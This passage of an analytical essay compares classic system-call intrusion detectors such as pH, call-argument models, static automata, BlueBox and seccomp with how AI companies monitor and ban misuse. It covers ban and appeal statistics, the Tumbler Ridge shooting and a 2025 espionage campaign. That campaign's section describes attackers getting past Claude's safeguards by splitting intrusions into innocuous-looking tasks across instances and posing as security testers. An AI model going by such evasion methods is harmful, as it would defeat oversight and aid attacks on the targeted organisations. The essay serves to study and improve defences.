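Distrust also limits what centres let the software do by itself. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most avoid automatic responses that could disrupt business. They give the example of the American retailer Target, which suffered a huge theft of card data in 2013. Target's new detection system flagged the malware, and analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

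Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) also interviewed people in these centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, but according to Alahmadi and colleagues, the interviewees did not consider false positives a significant issue. Benign triggers may explain part of the disagreement, because an analyst who thinks of an alarm about old Java as correct but unimportant wouldn't complain that the detector makes mistakes. Both studies rely on what people said about their work rather than on direct measurements of alarms.

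In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a real security problem. The analysts were right in 83% of cases but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly. Twelve people at one centre are too few to give a general error rate. But if reviewers at AI companies are similar, many of their correct decisions will come with poor explanations, which makes it harder for a user to contest a decision or for a supervisor to spot a wrong one.

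### From a flag to a ban

AI companies give software more authority than most of these centres do. Their classifiers block individual answers without human approval, and people get involved mainly when the company decides what to do about an account.

To find accounts that may be breaking its rules, OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. Staff review these accounts, and if they ban a user, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Staff investigate a smaller number of cases in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are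 unusually private.

Neither document gives the number of accounts the software flags, the share that reviewers dismiss, or how often reviewers are wrong. European law requires OpenAI to publish counts of its moderation decisions, but the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service.

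Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition).

This nearly eightfold jump in bans doesn't mean that misuse rose eightfold. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service and for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, and it doesn't break the bans down by reason. One person opening accounts automatically could add thousands of bans. The 2025 edition mentioned only breaches of the usage policy as grounds for action, so the older and newer counts may not cover the same kinds of bans. For the same reasons, dividing the bans by the number of users wouldn't give a base rate of harmful use.

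### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

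The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also said that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The software tracked the whole attack and collected the results across sessions, so the instances carrying out the tasks never had the full context. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

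The attackers in this campaign used decomposition, and it worked for a while. After the first alarm, Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. During that time, investigators must have connected evidence from several sessions and accounts, with Claude doing much of the analysis.

It is less clear whether joining sessions produced the first alarm. Anthropic attributes the detection only to "the sustained nature of the attack", which could mean that a cross-account monitor, a limit on request volume, or repeated alarms on one account caught it. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. A simple count might have exposed it, just as a count of print jobs would have exposed the attack on the printing program in 1998. But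 ordinary programmers also run agents that send requests quickly, so a count would also have caused false alarms.

Anthropic's report leaves out most of what someone would need to evaluate the monitor, including when the campaign began, how many accounts were involved, how many harmful requests succeeded before the first alarm, and how many innocent users set off the same alarm. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing new ways to investigate large distributed operations, which suggests it wasn't satisfied with the tools it had.

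A later analysis shows that such an attacker can look ordinary if judged by the number of attack techniques it uses. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and compared how many attack techniques each had used Claude for. The median was 16. The espionage group used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It still received the highest possible risk score because it had connected the techniques into an almost automatic operation.

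So a monitor that counts the capabilities an account has acquired, as *Magnet* proposes, might have flagged the group without putting it at the top of a reviewer's list. But Guru and colleagues compared only accounts that Anthropic had already banned, so their analysis can't show how well any of these features would separate attackers from the much larger number of legitimate programmers.

### Tumbler Ridge

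In February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days in June 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided against it.

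OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). They decided to ban the user but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police.

In a laboratory test, this would count as a success for the monitor. It flagged the right account, and the reviewers agreed that the user had broken the rules. But the reviewers then had to predict whether the user would attack someone, which is a different task from recognising violent text. People write about shootings in fiction, in anger and out of morbid interest, and attackers are probably rare even among those whose accounts OpenAI bans for violent content. Lowering the threshold would therefore send the police to many people who were never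 going to hurt anyone.

OpenAI has lowered its referral threshold anyway. It will now consider a referral even if the user hasn't mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister also wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. But the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should disclose more about how they handle such cases instead of reporting more users to the police.

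Outsiders can't easily judge between these positions because O'Leary's letter leaves out how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and what became of their users. If OpenAI had banned ten such people and one became a killer, its old threshold was reckless, but reporting everyone would have been hard to defend if it had banned 50,000. Knowing how this case ended also makes the warning look clearer than it may have in June 2025.

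The ban also failed in one respect. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. The letter doesn't say when the user opened that account or whether it contained anything alarming. A ban stops the company from helping a dangerous user through one account, but it also keeps the company from seeing what that user does next, unless it can recognise the person again.

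Court cases may reveal more. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that it made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the conversations (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Without them, nobody outside the company and the investigation can check whether the reviewers interpreted them reasonably.

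### Users flagged by mistake

Appeals give a rough idea of how often companies ban the wrong people. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans and 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024, with 1,500 appeals succeeding. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's figures, reports 1.45 million bans and 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, with 1,700 succeeding. In both periods, 3% to 4% of banned users appealed and 3% to 4% of the appeals succeeded.

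If all the users who didn't appeal deserved their bans, only about 0.1% of the bans in late 2025 were mistakes. If those users were innocent as often as the ones who appealed, about 3% were mistakes, or some 47,000 accounts. Neither assumption is reliable, because somebody running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent person may switch to another service instead of appealing. Anthropic also judges the appeals itself, so a mistake that its staff repeat on appeal isn't counted.

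Appeals also miss smaller interventions, such as refusals and weaker answers, because the user keeps their account and has nothing to appeal. In June 2026, after complaints, Anthropic promised to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Users who don't know that a monitor intervened will probably blame the model, so their complaints are a poor measure of false alarms unless the company discloses each intervention.

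No one seems to have published a count of the biologists or security researchers whom these monitors have wrongly blocked. There is indirect evidence that this happens, because Anthropic and OpenAI both run verification programmes so that defenders can keep making cybersecurity requests that the monitors might otherwise block.

Verifying a user's identity also has limits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes cases from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which scientific researchers misused the models. A reviewer who dismissed alarms because the user was a real scientist would have dismissed these cases.

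A monitor can also correctly detect misuse on an account whose owner did nothing wrong. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole an organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Forrest and colleagues expected in 1996 that their method would miss a similar intruder, one using a stolen password. Blocking the key would stop the attack, but treating the account's owner as the offender would punish a victim.

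### Why published cases give no miss rate

A company can publish only the misuse it has found, so its report would look the same whether it caught most of the misuse or little of it. Suppose it banned 1,000 accounts for fraud. Its recall would be 90% if it missed 111 others and 10% if it missed 9,000.

The published cases aren't a representative sample of the caught ones either. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail on them to classify the techniques, which favours users who left long, explicit records. A careful user who asked a few ambiguous questions would be less likely to be included, even if caught.

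Trends over time have the same weakness. In Guru and colleagues' sample, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scores also draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could change the scores even if users' behavior stayed the same.

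Reports of no misuse are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period covered by the September 2026 report, and pointed to the extra safeguards on Mythos. The safeguards may well have kept attackers away, but Anthropic would have reported the same thing if some attackers had used these models undetected.

Cases that outsiders find independently could help a company estimate its miss rate. Suppose police and security firms identified 50 people who had used an AI service for crime, and the company had already flagged 30 of them. Its recall for the kinds of crime that police and security firms discover would be about 60%. The Tumbler Ridge shooting allowed a similar check on one person. OpenAI had found one of the attacker's two accounts before the shooting.

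## Design choices that lasted

System-call researchers never agreed on a best detector, but several of their design choices outlived the detectors that introduced them. Other researchers kept building on some of these choices, and a few are part of software that people use every day. Everyday use is better evidence that a design works, because it tests the design with real users.

In 2008, Forrest and colleagues reviewed the line of work they had started. They concluded that the research had validated some of its founding principles, but they reported mixed adoption. Of the five principles they had taken from the immune system, designers had widely adopted only diversity between machines. Graded responses and adaptation to change were still controversial, and most researchers had ignored general mechanisms and operation without human help. Forrest and colleagues also knew of no paper that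 proposed a simpler way of monitoring system calls than theirs. Other researchers had mostly added to the method, and Forrest and colleagues warned that a poor choice of test data could easily make one version look better than another.

### A narrow, stable and dangerous target

The 1996 detector watched only privileged programs, which can do the most damage and tend to repeat a small set of jobs. Its successor, pH, watched every program on the computer, so it gave some idea of what happens without that restriction. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, describe running it on their own machines. Privileged programs such as the mail server settled into a stable profile after a day or two and then caused few anomalies. A web browser and a text editor, which were large and behaved in more varied ways, tended never to settle, so pH never began checking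 them.

The X server, which controls the display on Unix machines, was privileged but not stable. It made so many repetitive calls that pH soon treated its profile as complete, even though those calls were not a representative sample of its behaviour. When the user then did something new, pH slowed the X server down and could freeze the whole session. These are two researchers' impressions of their own computers, not a controlled comparison, but they support the original choice.

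If a monitor watches only a few kinds of program, attackers can target the others. Somayaji and Forrest expected this problem and suggested that monitors might also have to cover browsers and word processors as web pages and documents came to contain more running code. pH had trouble learning programs of those kinds.

AI companies similarly focus their strictest monitors on a few subjects, such as biological weapons and hacking. This seems to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's classifiers blocked far less traffic once their rules covered only chemical weapons, although other changes may have contributed.

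A subject such as chemical weapons is narrow and dangerous, but questions about it are not stable, because people ask for many different reasons. A monitor therefore needs a description of the harm instead of a profile of normal questions. The choice to monitor only what is narrow, dangerous and stable transfers fully only to agents with one fixed job. It also does little about fraud or harassment, where the harmful requests are spread across ordinary subjects.

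### Seeing more of each event

Wagner and Soto urged designers to record more about each call than its name, and two studies measured what this gains and costs.

In 2006, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, ignored the order of calls and examined only their arguments. For each kind of call a program makes, their detector learns how long the text arguments usually are, how often characters repeat in them, how they are structured, and whether a value comes from a small fixed set. The length model is simple enough to work through by hand. If the file names a program opens have a mean length μ and a variance σ², a longer name of length l gets the score

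p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²

The score comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a value can fall far from the mean, whatever the distribution. A low score means the name is suspicious. With a mean of 20 characters and a variance of 100, a name of 40 characters scores 0.25 and one of 400 characters scores about 0.0007.

The detector combines the scores in a Bayesian network, a model of how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. For example, the network gives less weight to the mix of characters when the text is very short. When Mutz and colleagues set the threshold to catch every attack, the network raised about half as many false alarms as adding up the scores did.

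They compared the detector with four others on the system-call logs from the 1999 Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, which contained 25 attacks on four programs:

| Detector | Attacks missed (of 25) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| List of normal call sequences | 3 | 208 |
| Sets of calls, ignoring order | 3 | 116 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2 | 179 |
| Clustering | 12 | 158 |
| Call arguments | 0 | 39 |

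All 25 attacks overflowed a program's memory with oversized input, which often shows up in the system-call arguments. The paper counts the 39 false alarms as program runs in one place and as single calls in another, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

A trial on the research group's own mail server provides better evidence about false alarms. After two days of training, the detector monitored three programs for five days and raised 15 false alarms in about 496,000 calls, or only three a day. A busier server would produce more. The overhead was also modest. A file server handling 210 monitored calls a second showed no visible slowdown. In a stress test with about 3,000 calls a second, processor load rose from about 40% to 58%.

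Inoue and Somayaji argued that a detector which records more features needs more training to avoid false alarms. The result of Mutz and colleagues shows that how a detector generalises also matters. Their detector could accept a file name it had never seen if the name resembled earlier ones, while the sequence detector accepted only what was on its list.

In *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, Gao, Reiter and Song (2004) studied a different kind of extra information, the chain of return addresses in a program's memory when it makes a system call. These addresses show which functions are active and where each will resume. Gao and colleagues compared detectors that differed in whether they read these addresses, whether they treated calls singly or in groups that always occur together, and how many calls or groups they remembered.

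The detectors were trained on between four and nine million calls from four versions of web and file-transfer servers. A computer then searched for the shortest trace of calls that would carry out one common attack without raising an alarm. For one version of the Apache web server, a detector that read return addresses and kept one call in memory accepted a 28-call trace. When the detector kept two calls in memory, no such trace existed.

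Reading the addresses raised the time for a large computing job from 80.2 to 84.9 seconds, or about 6%. Gao and colleagues recommended always reading them, along with grouping calls and remembering the last two groups. However, they tested only one attack and assumed that the training data covered all normal behaviour, so they didn't measure false alarms. They also showed that an attacker who controls the program can forge the addresses, although this takes space the attacker may not have. Mutz, Robertson and colleagues (2007) later combined the calls' arguments with information about the program's state, and reported that their detector was more precise than earlier ones.

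This choice also works well for conversations. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in the systems that used it. Zavrak's detector for attacks on agents improved greatly once it could read the contents of tool calls.

Anthropic's probe resembles the detectors that read a program's memory, because it uses numbers the model computes internally. These numbers may be harder to forge than a program's memory, because a chat user can influence them only through text, while an intruder's code can write directly into the memory of a program it has taken over. Even with this extra evidence, a monitor can't distinguish a pharmacist from a poisoner who has the same conversation.

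### Deriving the rules from the program

In 2001, Wagner and Dean proposed avoiding false alarms by deriving the permitted traces from the program's source code. Their method uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find every point where the program can make a system call and which calls can come next. It then builds an automaton that accepts every sequence the program can produce when it runs correctly.

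A call that the automaton rejects can't have come from the program's own code. In *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, Giffin, Jha and Miller (2004) used the same approach on compiled programs, whose source code is often unavailable. They warn that an imprecise model may still accept an attack.

Much of the imprecision comes from functions that a program calls from more than one place. Suppose a program uses the same function to write to its log when it starts and when it shuts down. A simple automaton accepts a trace that enters the function during start-up and leaves it during shutdown, which the real program can never do. A model that tracks where each function will return excludes this path, but early versions were very slow. According to Mutz and colleagues, Wagner and Dean reported more than an hour of extra processing for a single mail transaction. Giffin and colleagues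 developed an efficient version that was about ten times as precise as the simple automaton. Interest in the approach continued, and *Korset* (Ben-Cohen and Wool, 2008), a paper with "Zero False-Alarm" in its title, presented another detector for Linux.

Even a precise model accepts any abuse of the program's own code, such as debugging access that an administrator forgot to turn off. Forrest and colleagues mention two remedies. The analysis can account for the program's configuration, or a detector can start from the code, then refine its model by observing normal runs. The second remedy can bring back some false alarms, because observation can miss legitimate behaviour.

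This method has no counterpart in open conversation, because no program text defines which conversations a company permits. The closest thing to a program is the language model itself, but it can produce almost any text, including harmful text, so a monitor that accepted everything it could write would never raise an alarm. A company's usage policy describes permitted conversations, but a person or another model has to interpret it. SpecGuard's rules are exact, but people wrote them, and its text matchers can be wrong about whether a rule applies. So a useful monitor of open conversation can't rule out false alarms in this way.

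Some agents are a partial exception. If ordinary code makes an agent read an invoice, look up the supplier and then file a payment request, a monitor could derive the permitted order of tool calls from that code. It would never flag a normal run for being out of order. But it would accept a payment to the wrong supplier, because the code fixes the steps but not their contents.

### Slowing a program down instead of stopping it

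By 2000, commercial intrusion detection products could end connections and kill programs automatically, but Somayaji and Forrest thought the risk of a mistaken response was too high for wide use. They designed pH to make small corrections when it had little evidence and larger ones as evidence accumulated.

pH counts how many of a program's last 128 system calls were anomalous. If this count, a, is above zero, it delays each call by

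delay = k × 2ᵃ

where k is a constant that the administrator sets. In the tests, k was 0.04 seconds. One anomalous call therefore led to a delay of 0.08 seconds per call, four led to 0.64 seconds, and ten would lead to about 41 seconds. Long delays end many attacks without pH having to kill anything, because most network connections close after waiting too long. pH could also block a program with too many recent anomalies from starting another program.

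Somayaji and Forrest tested both responses on three attacks, each of which gave an intruder full rights over the machine:

| Attack | Delays alone | Blocking new programs |
|---|---|---|
| Back door in a remote-login server | Slowed the intruder down | Stopped the attack |
| Memory overflow in the same server | Slowed the intruder down | Stopped the attack |
| Flaw in the Linux kernel, reached through the mail server | Held the attack up for at least two hours | Had no effect |

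Neither response would have been enough by itself. In the overflow test, the intruder still got a command shell with full rights, though each of the shell's system calls took an extra 0.64 seconds. Somayaji and Forrest hoped this delay would make an intruder think the attack wasn't working, but a patient one would still have controlled the machine. The mail-server attack was easier to delay because it caused so many anomalies, 47 in one process alone.

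The monitoring added little delay in ordinary use. A very simple system call took 5.9 microseconds instead of 1.2, but compiling the Linux kernel took only about 4% longer, and the video game Quake 2 ran at the same speed. pH's response to unusual behaviour caused more trouble. Besides freezing the display, pH slowed small programs that showed the time or the battery level, and users sometimes had to tell it to accept those programs' behaviour. An attacker could also provoke unusual but harmless behaviour in a program to make pH slow it down, and there was some risk that pH would learn an intrusion as part of a program's normal behaviour.

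Forrest and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the delay for an isolated anomaly was usually too small to notice. That can't have been true of every program at the setting used in these tests. One anomaly stays in the count for 128 calls, so at 0.08 seconds per call it adds about ten seconds of delay. This would stall a program that makes hundreds of calls in quick succession but hardly affect one that makes few.

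Delays did not become the standard response to unusual system calls. Primary Response, a commercial product based on the system-call method, first tried to prevent code injection, then blocked anomalous calls that changed files. Delays were more successful in networking, where Hewlett-Packard sold a product that slowed the spread of viruses by limiting how fast a computer could open new connections when it behaved unusually.

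The principle of a graded response transfers to AI services, where companies already choose between mild and severe responses to an alarm. Delay is less useful, because someone who needs a single dangerous answer can wait for it. Delay would do more against a campaign that depends on speed, such as the espionage operation of 2025, and would give investigators more time.

pH's exponential formula would be a poor choice for conversations. It relies on attacks producing clusters of anomalies while most false alarms are isolated, but false alarms in conversations can also come in clusters. Under this formula, a nurse whose questions about overdoses caused ten alarms would wait 512 times as long for each answer as a user with one alarm.

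### Setting limits in advance

An operating system can restrict what a program is able to do instead of deciding whether an attack is under way. *BlueBoX* (Chari and Cheng, 2003) describes a system of this kind built at IBM. Each monitored program has a rule file listing the files it may open, the users whose rights it may take on, and the other resources it may use. The kernel checks every system call against the rules and can refuse any that breaks them.

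The example of a file-transfer server shows how restricting system calls limits the damage an intruder can do. The server normally runs with few rights but briefly regains full rights to open a network port. BlueBox allowed it only three kinds of system call during those moments. An intruder who took over the server and regained full rights could therefore do very little with them, even though BlueBox could not detect the takeover.

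People have to write BlueBox's rules, using what they know about the program, its configuration and logs of its normal runs, and new versions of the program may need new rules. To save work, Chari and Cheng identified 72 system calls that they considered harmless. They expected BlueBox to slow the Apache web server by 8% to 10%, or by about 5% after further improvements. They also expected it to raise fewer false alarms than detectors that learn normal behaviour, but gave no count to support this. BlueBox can't stop an attack that does its damage within the program's own memory.

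Linux now has a built-in way to limit system calls, called seccomp. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that a program gives the kernel a small filter, which the kernel runs on each of the program's system calls. The filter can allow the call, log it, refuse it, pass the decision to another program, or kill the calling program. Further filters can only add restrictions, and any programs the filtered program starts inherit its filters.

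Seccomp has a narrower purpose than BlueBox. Programs never use many of the system calls open to them, and some of those calls contain bugs that an attacker could exploit. Seccomp can block the unused calls, which leaves less kernel code within an attacker's reach. The Linux kernel documentation warns that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other protections.

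A filter also can't check which file a program is opening. The program passes the kernel the memory address of the file name, and filters aren't allowed to follow such addresses. This restriction avoids a problem in BlueBox, which checked the file name when the call began. By the time the kernel opened the file, the name could refer to a different one. Chari and Cheng added a second check after the call, but conceded that the effects of some calls are hard to reverse.

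Google's Chrome browser relies on seccomp. According to *Linux Sandboxing*, a page from Chrome's open-source base, Chromium, the browser has two layers of protection. The first denies the processes that display web pages access to most resources, so they have to request what they need from a more privileged process. The second, seccomp, restricts how much of the kernel they can reach. Chromium uses seccomp wherever the Linux kernel supports it, but no longer uses SELinux or AppArmor, two other systems for enforcing access rules. The kernel documentation also suggests that software for managing containers, the isolated environments in which many servers run their programs, can use seccomp to intercept particular system calls and control how they are handled.

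Seccomp probably lasted because it doesn't rely on people to read alarms, many of which would be false when attacks are rare. A program's developers can write its filter and test the two together. If the filter blocks a call the program needs, a feature fails, and they can correct the filter before release. But a filter can't prevent misuse of the calls a program needs. For example, a mail server has to send mail, so an intruder can use it to send more.

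Limits of this kind work well for AI agents. An agent that has no tool for sending email can't send a fraudulent one, even if someone has deceived it. The operator can also require a person or another program to approve risky actions, much as Chrome's page processes must request resources.

They work poorly for chat, where the model essentially only sends text to the user. A company can't block that without shutting down the service, but it can limit how many requests an account makes and reserve some answers for people who have proved who they are, as OpenAI does for verified security defenders.

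But verified access still depends on a classifier to recognise the restricted requests. Seccomp can identify a forbidden system call unambiguously by its number, whereas a conversation monitor has to infer from the text whether a question belongs to a restricted subject, so it can still block harmless questions and miss harmful ones.
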